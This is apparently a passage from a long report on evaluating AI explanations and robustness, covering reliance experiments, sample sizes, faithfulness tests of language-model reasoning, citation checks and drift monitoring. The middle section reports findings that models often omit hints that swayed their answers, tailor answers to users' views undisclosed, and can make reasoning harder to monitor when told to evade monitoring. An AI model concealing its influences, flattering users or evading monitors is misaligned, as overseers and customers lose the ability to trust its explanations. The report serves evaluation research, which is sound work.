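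When predicting the AI, people trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the realistic task, where they made their own decisions, they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, even though they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when shown similar meals.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A loan officer who uses the credit model has to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, which is desirable only where the system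 deserves the trust.

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that explanations make officers readier to follow it:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 77 |

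With the explanations, officers make more correct decisions overall but catch half as many of the model's mistakes. If the bank employs them mainly to catch those mistakes, the explanations have made things worse. The bank should therefore report results separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

A tester can measure the effect of the advice by having officers decide alone, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. The tester counts how often they switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and from a correct answer to wrong advice. The comparison group should see the same advice without an explanation, because otherwise the effect of the advice could be mistaken for the effect of the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues outline such a study, in which nurses choose which patient gets an intensive-care bed, with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the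 time.

The procedure itself can change behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people performed best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Officers who encounter a mistake in every fifth case may also become more suspicious than they would be at work, where mistakes may be much rarer.

### An experiment with credit decisions

The experiment closest to the bank's problem comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults and had each judge five invented credit decisions as if they were the applicant. Participants could accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In the first wrongful refusal, the algorithm used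 a debt-collection record that the applicant did not have. In the second, it considered only debt collection, although the applicant earned £180,000 and used little of their credit. In the third, it ignored the applicant's income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not identify which facts mattered. The second gave only the factors that the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction, much like a feature attribution. The third added averages and data sources to those factors, and the fourth also gave the exact rule. The table shows the result for the first explanation and the change in percentage points for the others:

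| | All data | Factors | Factors and context | Factors, context and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
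| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The three fuller accounts of the algorithm's reasoning scored higher on satisfaction, confidence and one of the comprehension questions, but people who read them made worse judgments. These readers were no more likely to reject correct decisions, so general suspicion does not explain the difference. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether the lender had followed it and thought less about whether the logic made sense, but the experiment was not designed to test this idea.

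The experiment is a poor reason for the bank to leave the factors out of its letters. Listing the factors made people slightly better at noticing wrong data, which is the kind of error an applicant can most easily prove. The bank's own reviewers are better placed to catch an unreasonable rule. The participants had also not really been refused credit, and the researchers used a simplified model to decide which answers were correct. But the experiment does undermine any claim that a letter helps applicants challenge errors if the only evidence is that applicants found the letter helpful.

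### When explanations improve decisions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations of a language model's advice had opposite results on two kinds of puzzle. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from the language model or a heatmap from another model. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

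Another experiment used logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with 80 people in four groups and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%. The second group followed more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones that people wrote, and in this experiment people who saw experts' explanations got 55.5% right. The language model's explanations also got the highest satisfaction ratings, so satisfaction matched performance this time.

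The difference may be because readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question more easily than against a pattern of shapes. But even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, found evidence that explanations can both discourage and encourage people to follow wrong advice in the same task. In the 2026 experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some also saw which features had driven its advice. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was in itself associated with fewer switches from a correct answer to wrong advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more such switches. The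 experiment randomised only the explanations, so the evidence about these beliefs is correlational.

The best estimate of the average effect comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 12 percentage points, that smaller gain would be about one percentage point.

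Even that estimate may be too high, because the added benefit was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias but 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. A small average can hide large effects in particular tasks, so the bank cannot tell from it whether its own explanations help.

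Little of this evidence concerns experienced staff. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. The interventions had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose loan officers decide 70% of difficult cases correctly, and the bank wants to know whether explanations raise this to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of independent decisions in each group is about

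n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. This gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions with explanations and 1,250 without. Larger effects are much cheaper to detect, and a rise from 70% to 80% would need only about 290 per group.

Many published studies are far too small to detect effects of the usual size. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people per group in their second and third experiments, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, ten times Haag's average. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 would take about 1,940 people per group. When a study as small as Cohen's finds no significant difference between two explanations, that does not show that they work equally well.

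The bank might hope to get 1,250 decisions from 25 officers with 50 cases each. But these decisions are not independent, because some officers are better than others. The required number has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per officer and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same officer. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and the bank needs about 4,300 decisions per group, or 87 officers. At ten minutes a case, both groups together would take 1,450 working hours. Giving each officer more cases helps only a little, since even an unlimited number would leave the bank needing 63 officers per group.

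The bank needs fewer officers if each one works on some cases with explanations and on others without, because differences between officers then largely cancel out. But officers may apply what they learned from the explanations to later cases without them, so Haag excluded such designs from the meta-analysis.

The bank also needs cases with known answers. It can use old loans whose outcomes it knows, but not applications it refused. Or it can plant errors in the data and count how many the officers catch, though this doesn't measure their lending judgment as a whole.

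Customers are easier to recruit in large numbers, at least from an online panel. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the credit experiment needed 2,215 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. The number is higher than 1,250 partly because results vary most near 50%, and partly because the researchers set a stricter standard to allow for three comparisons.

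Testing with people the bank has actually refused is slower. If 1% of its 60,000 refusals a year rest on wrong data, only 600 people a year have such an error to find, so collecting 2,500 would take more than four years. A US lender also cannot withhold the reasons from a comparison group, so it would have to compare two lawful versions of the letter. A comprehension question is quicker because every refused applicant can answer it. If one in ten replies, the bank needs to send 25,000 letters to get 2,500 answers, which would take five months of refusals.

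### What a few interviews can find

In a think-aloud interview, an applicant reads the refusal letter and says what they think each part means and what they would do next. Ten interviews take a few days and can reveal misunderstandings that the interviewer did not anticipate, whereas a comprehension question only detects those its author thought of.

A few interviews will usually reveal a common misunderstanding. If one affects 20% of applicants, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen interviewees will have it. If it affects 2%, the chance is only 18%, so ten interviews that reveal no misunderstandings are weak evidence that a letter is safe to send to 60,000 people.

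If three of ten applicants misread "short credit history", as in the earlier example, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This evidence is enough to justify rewriting the phrase, which costs almost nothing, but not to justify an expensive change to the model or to tell a supervisor how many customers had misread their letters.

The choice of interviewees matters more than usual when there are so few. Suh and colleagues found studies that relied on two or three experts, and cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to design. The bank should therefore interview people who have never worked on the model, including applicants who read English with difficulty. It should also interpret their behavior in the interview with some caution. Buçinca and colleagues concluded from their own think-aloud study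 that thinking aloud may make people think harder than usual, so an applicant who works out what the letter means in an interview might have given up on it at home.

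## Testing the explanations language models give of themselves

The firm with the customer-service assistant can interview its customers as the bank does, but feature attribution will be of little use to it. The assistant's input may run to thousands of words, including the firm's instructions, several help pages and everything the customer has written, and few people could make sense of a separate number for each word. The output is long too, and the input words that led to "no refund" may differ from those that led to "within 14 days". Without access to the model's internals, the firm would also need the roughly 20,000 calls estimated earlier to compute the attributions for each answer.

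But the assistant also produces explanations in words, and the firm can test those. The firm can ask the assistant for its reasons after it answers. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, though the vendor may not show it.

### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the tester asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that a professor would choose B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of switches in which the explanation mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of switches and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

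In customer service, a cue is often in material that software retrieves, such as a customer's record. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location matters, using 15 models that anyone can download. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, with evidence of the user's own views. The same evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. They counted a case only if the model took no firm side without the cue. Another model then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the user's views. The main score is

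undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those don't state the decision, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The OLMo models rarely stated the decision when the cue came from a tool, but they scored low on undisclosed influence because they also rarely followed such cues.

Undisclosed influence was higher for cues from tools than for cues in users' messages on all 15 models. The difference was 0.03 for Gemma 4-E4B, 0.06 for GLM 5.2, 0.17 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.21 for Qwen 3.5-27B. A firm that planted cues only in customers' messages would therefore probably overestimate how faithful its assistant's explanations are when it works from retrieved records. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference on seven models and widened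 it on four. On the three Qwen models, the difference narrowed mostly because undisclosed influence rose for cues in users' messages.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that cue tests rely on weaknesses that will disappear as models improve, leaving nothing to measure. But answers still followed Gema and colleagues' cues 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to a sound argument for answer B, which the reasoning then reports accurately. The reasoning may also reach the answer independently and mention the hint only in a final check, so searching for keywords can mislead.

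Even a perfect score covers only the cues the tester planted. An assistant's explanations might always mention a customer's VIP status but never the effect of angry language, and the assistant would still score perfectly if the tester planted only VIP status.

### What the reasoning text reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a broader set of 13 evaluations. Some plant cues, while others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether a monitoring model can tell which steps the tested model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. In almost every setting, the monitor did substantially better when it could read the tested model's reasoning than when it could see only that model's actions and answers.

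However, OpenAI got very poor results on a task involving sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gema and colleagues got similar results. When GPT-5.6-Luna tried to detect answers tailored to the user's views, seeing the reasoning improved its score by at most 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reasoning text may therefore be least useful for checking whether an assistant gave in to a persistent customer.

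Models' visible explanations seem to reveal less than their reasoning does. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and the replies alone gave a monitor less information than the replies and the reasoning behind them together. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer, which is usually all that customers see.

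Newer models' reasoning is not necessarily more revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra is less likely to violate safety and security restrictions. The finding about monitoring comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to ordinary questions about refunds.

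### Predicting answers to altered questions

A prediction test applies forward simulation, described earlier, to a language model's explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

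normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, and the score is 0.30. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models' own explanations contained some information that other models could not supply.

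Even when explanations help on average, some can be very bad. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

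The choice of altered questions affects the score. If they differ too much from the original, the predictor needs facts about the model that no explanation of the first answer would contain. The study therefore used real records that differed in at most two features. The predictor also has to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong, so the predictor's instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) state that the model makes mistakes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and models as predictors. The firm should do the same before claiming that its explanations help customers, because a customer may miss information in an explanation that another model would use.

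Even a high score does not show how the model reached its answer. If the assistant always cites a rule against refunding opened software, readers may predict its refusals well even if it was really reacting to the word "software".

The firm can also change the input and observe the result, without relying on the assistant's explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2.

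Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predicting model three tools that read the internals of the model under study. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made from the conversation alone. The firm may therefore lose less than it seems when the vendor refuses access to the internals.

### Altering the written reasoning

A model could write plausible reasoning that its answer does not depend on. To check this, a tester can cut the reasoning off halfway or insert an error, such as changing "bought 10 days ago" to "bought 40 days ago", and have the model answer from the altered text. The score is the share of answers that change. The tester also has to rerun the unaltered reasoning, because some answers vary even when the reasoning stays the same.

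If the answers stay the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary, or the model may have corrected the error. If the answers change, the model used the reasoning, though other things may also have influenced it. For example, a note about VIP status could lead the model to write a one-sided argument for a refund and then follow it. The answer would then depend heavily on reasoning that doesn't mention the note.

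### Two metrics that disagree

Testers can similarly alter an explanation that a model writes after its answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compared two metrics of this kind on the same explanations from four older or smaller models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B.

One is a composite metric that averages three scores between 0 and 1:

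- **Questions:** The model writes about five questions based on the explanation. The score is the share that it then judges answerable from the explanation.
- **Rewriting:** The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question using the new version. The score is 1 if its answer changes and 0 otherwise.
- **Deletion:** The model names five important words, and the tester deletes them all. The score is 0 unless the model reports that it now has too little information. If it does, the tester deletes the words one at a time, and the score is the share of deletions after which the model reports this again.

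The other, an edit metric, resembles the rewriting step. The model changes the explanation as little as possible to make it support a chosen alternative answer, then answers again in a new session. The explanation counts as faithful if the model's answer switches to that alternative.

The results below are averages over the four models:

| Question set | Explanations per model | Metrics disagree | Faithful on composite metric only | Faithful on edit metric only |
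|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 310 | 48% | 104 | 46 |
| Causal judgment | 190 | 53% | 32 | 70 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 250 | 52% | 119 | 10 |

Replacing either metric with a coin toss would produce about 50% disagreement. Which metric was more lenient also varied by task. The composite metric was more lenient for all four models on the common-sense questions, while the edit metric was more lenient for three of the four on causal judgment.

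Some of the disagreement depends on where the researchers set the threshold for the composite metric. The metric has no natural pass mark, so they counted scores in the top quarter as faithful. A quarter of the 310 common-sense explanations is about 78, but an average of 104 passed on this metric alone, probably because many scores tied at the threshold.

A more basic problem is that both metrics rely heavily on whether the model follows an edited explanation, which may have little to do with how it reached its original answer. A model that followed any text it was given would pass the edit metric even if its explanation was made up. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that neither metric directly reveals the model's reasoning, and advise treating disagreement as measurement uncertainty.

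### Checking citations

If the assistant cites help pages, the firm can check whether each cited passage supports the statement it follows. *MMLongCite* (2025) measures citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements supported by their cited passages taken together. Precision is the share of citations for which the statement has full support with the citation but not without it.

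Suppose a reply makes four statements with five citations. Two statements each have one citation that supports them. Another cites two pages that both contain the rule it states, and the last cites a page that doesn't support it. Recall is 3/4, but precision is only 2/5, because neither of the two pages with the same rule is necessary. The bank had the same problem with its two records of one debt. The duplicate doesn't harm a customer, so recall matters more to the firm.

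The firm should also count partial support as a failure. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026) marks a claim as fully, partially or not supported, but the reported rate combines full and partial support. If a help page allows refunds within 30 days for unopened items and the assistant leaves out "unopened", the page partially supports the statement, but the statement would still mislead a customer who has opened the box.

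Excluding citations or sentences from a test can also change the result. *InsightRAG* counts references it cannot check as unsupported. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) covers 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. It starts from pages it could retrieve, then removes unsuitable sentences, such as fragments of code. The share of citations it could evaluate ranged from 85.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 99.3% for Claude Sonnet. A firm comparing vendors should report this share beside the score.

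A supported statement can still be wrong if the page is out of date or another page contains an exception. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) adds that a model may produce a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a suitable citation. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, such a citation is a justification but not a rationale. The firm can use the earlier 100-call test to find out whether the page affected the answer.

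### Using a second model as judge

Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so testers usually have a second model grade them. This works best when the second model is given everything needed to decide, such as a statement and the passage it cites. Dhaini and colleagues warn against asking a model to rate faithfulness directly, because it would mainly assess how good the explanation sounds.

Judges can disagree substantially even on simple questions. In *Lie to Me*, one judge scored the models' overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while a method that combined text patterns with a different model scored it at 82.6%. For hints based on the user's opinion, the gap was 43 percentage points. Gema and colleagues used both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna to judge every response. The two judges' agreement on whether the reasoning stated the decision was 0.75, on a scale that corrects for chance and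 has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6-Luna found more such statements for every model, but the main comparisons held with either judge. Comparing two versions of the assistant using the same judge is therefore more trustworthy than either version's score alone.

Gema and colleagues also hid the final answer from the judge that read the reasoning, so that the answer could not influence its marks. But two judges can make the same mistake, so the firm also needs people to check a sample. For *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), two authors independently marked 50 examples on the same questions as the judge, GPT-5.4. With a sample this small, a judge that agrees with people on 45 of 50 examples could have a true agreement rate from about 78% to 97%.

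Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of supported statements and misses half of the unsupported ones. If it flags 6% of statements as unsupported, the true figure is about 10%. A random sample of 50 would contain only about five unsupported statements, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The firm can get a better estimate by changing a date or an amount in a few hundred correct statements and counting how many changes the judge detects.

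### What the firm can run

The table gives possible test sizes for the assistant, assuming that the assistant states its decision in a fixed, machine-readable format and gives its reasons in the same reply.

| Test | Example size | Calls to the assistant | Calls to a judge or predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 20 cases, 30 runs each with and without the cue | 1,200 | Up to 600 |
| Prediction | 1,000 pairs of questions, one predictor | 2,000 | 2,000 |
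| Altered reasoning | 100 answers, four cuts and one unaltered version, ten runs each | 5,000 | None |
| Edit metric | 100 explanations | 300 | None |
| Composite metric | 100 explanations, five questions each | 1,200 to 2,200 | None |
| Citation support | 600 cited statements from the logs | None | 600 |

For the cue test, the firm could add the note "long-standing customer" to the records of people whose refund requests break the rules. With 30 runs with the note and 30 without, the measured difference in the refund rate could be off by as much as 25 percentage points, so the firm can use only cues with a large effect. Suppose the note raises the refund rate from 10% to 60%. About 10 of every 60 refunds would have happened without it, so even perfectly faithful explanations would mention the note in only about 83% of refunds.

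The prediction test needs many pairs because the gains are small. If explanations change 12% of predictions from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, the net gain is 6 percentage points. With 200 pairs, the margin of error would also be about 6 points, while with 1,000 it would be under 3.

The firm cannot run the altered-reasoning test if the vendor hides the reasoning text, or if the interface shows the text but does not accept an edited version. If the vendor shows only a summary, the summary may omit a cue that the full reasoning mentioned. The firm can still run the other tests on the visible explanation, which is what customers read. It could also tell the assistant to write its reasons before its decision, but the assistant may already have reached that decision in its hidden reasoning.

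These results apply to one version of the model. After an update, the firm could first repeat the cue test on five cases, which takes 300 calls, and run the full set if the results have changed. It can check citations continuously from new logs. If the judge is also a vendor's model, an update to the judge can change the scores even if the assistant hasn't changed. The firm should therefore keep a fixed set of statements that people have marked, and have the judge mark them again before each round of tests.

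## Measuring robustness to changing conditions

A system's accuracy figure, like a test of its explanations, applies to one version of the system and one set of inputs. The bank's applicants will change over the years, and the firm's customers may ask about products that did not exist when the firm tested the assistant. Before release, both organisations can test their systems with unfamiliar data and simulated faults. After release, they have to keep checking them, often without knowing the correct answers.

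### Unfamiliar groups, periods and sites

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. Both parts contain the same mix of people and dates, so this ordinary accuracy is weak evidence about other conditions. A harder test holds out a whole group, period or site. For example, the bank could train a model on loans made up to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024, or train it on every region except one and test it there. The result is

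drop = ordinary accuracy − accuracy under the changed conditions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness by dividing a system's score under changed conditions by its original score. A fall from 90% to 81% therefore counts as a ratio of 0.9 rather than a drop of 9 points. They cap the ratio at 1, so a system gets no credit for doing better under changed conditions.

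The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy in any group. With invented figures, the assistant's results might look like this:

| Customer's message | Share of messages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 50% | 98% |
| Several questions | 30% | 95% |
| A pasted email thread | 20% | 82% |

The average accuracy is 93.9%, but the worst-group accuracy is 82%. The worst-group figure is less reliable than the average because each group contains fewer cases. If a tester splits the data into 20 groups of 100 cases, and the true accuracy is 90% in all of them, the lowest result will typically be about 84% by chance. The tester should therefore choose the groups in advance and retest the worst one on new cases.

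If the bank trained the model on loans from the last downturn, testing it on those loans will make it look better than it is. The bank can train another version without those loans and test that version on them, but the result is only indirect evidence about the model it will use.

### Simulated faults

The bank can also test the model by adding faults to old applications. For example, it can take 10,000 loans with known outcomes, blank out the income field, score the applications again and measure the drop in performance. It can also substitute a credit-bureau figure that is a month out of date, or enter monthly income in the field for annual income. The outcomes stay the same, so testing each fault takes only 10,000 runs of the model. The bank may have to write these tests itself, because most of the open-source tools that Owotogbe and colleagues found focus on deep learning and deliberate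 attacks.

The size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that losing a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in updating one feature can do a lot.

Faults in the assistant's surroundings include a failed search of the help pages and an order record in an unexpected format. Rabanser and colleagues simulated such faults for 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They made tools fail with a probability of 20% and, in separate runs, changed details such as field names and date formats. Most models did nearly as well as they had without the faults. The models differed more from one another when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

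Simulated faults predict real ones only roughly. The best evidence comes from photographs. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that identify the objects in street scenes. They compared each model's performance on artificially damaged images with its performance on real images taken at night and in bad weather:

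| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | Night, fog, rain and snow | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The study concludes that simulated damage is a reliable substitute for real damage. That is reasonable for choosing between models over a range of conditions, but not for any particular condition. A high correlation also doesn't mean that performance drops by the same amount under simulated and real damage. If the bank finds a 2-point drop with simulated missing incomes, it shouldn't expect exactly that drop when a data supplier fails. It can check the simulation against any real failure recorded in its logs.

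### Rewording and reformatting

Customers can ask for the same refund in hundreds of ways. The assistant is consistent if its answers stay equally good when only the wording or format changes, or when the same request is run again.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models. GPT-4.1 got these results:

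| Question set | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions whose grade varied with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy changes little because the answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. The factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the variation is between a wrong answer and no answer.

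Faghih and colleagues also count the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. This strict accuracy is closer to what the firm wants, but it depends on the number of wordings. If a model independently has a 98% chance of answering each wording correctly, its strict accuracy is 90% with five wordings and 67% with twenty. The firm should therefore keep the number of wordings fixed and report it.

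A reworded question may also mean something slightly different. People who checked about 1,250 of the study's pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set. A few faulty rewordings could account for part of a 3-point drop, although the researchers reached the same conclusions with a stricter check.

GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy as openly downloadable ones when testers altered the prompt. The paper reports how far accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst alteration, and the gap between the best and worst alterations. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest improvements in the latest models.

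Testers also have to agree on what counts as an alteration. *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 alterations, such as typing errors and changes of case, so that different teams can apply the same ones. It cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. If the firm compares vendors only on tidy questions, it could pick a vendor whose model does worse on its customers' real messages.

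### Repeated runs

The assistant can also give different answers to exactly the same message. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if every run fails, so the firm has to report accuracy beside it. A system that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 with five runs, not 0. The researchers found that consistency was still low or modest in the newest models, even with the setting for deliberate randomness at zero where the vendor allowed it.

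*SEATauBench* (2026) divides the probability that all of several runs succeed by the probability that a single run does, which gives a ratio that is easier to interpret for customer service. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 90% of runs. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, the ratio is 1. If it has a 90% chance of success on each run of every task, the ratio for three runs is 0.9³ ÷ 0.9 = 0.81. A firm can fix the first assistant by having staff handle the kind of task it fails on, but this won't work for the second because any task may fail.

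Models differ widely in how consistently they answer across repeated runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer surveys as particular respondents, ten times each. On one survey, chance-corrected agreement between runs was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini.

The firm should compare the assistant's actions rather than its exact words. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. But agents were correct 90% of the time in the conditions where they chose tools most consistently, and 61% in the others. If the assistant only sometimes looks up the order before deciding on a refund, the firm has found a likely source of errors without checking whether any answers were correct.

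### Measuring drift in the inputs

Once a system is in use, the correct answers are often unavailable. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts. Practitioners described difficulty detecting drift, setting baselines and thresholds, and finding good reference answers. The report doesn't measure how well any monitoring method works.

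Inputs are available immediately, so organisations often monitor those instead. The usual statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases in each category at two times:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose more of the assistant's customers start pasting in email threads:

| Customer's message | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
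|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Several questions | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| A pasted email thread | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.063. By convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means action is needed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) points out that these levels have no statistical basis, because how much the index varies by chance depends on the number of cases and categories. With ten categories and only 100 cases at each time, the index would exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time even if nothing had changed.

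Ba recommends a test that takes the numbers into account. If n and m are the numbers of cases at the two times, the tester calculates

PSI × nm ÷ (n + m)

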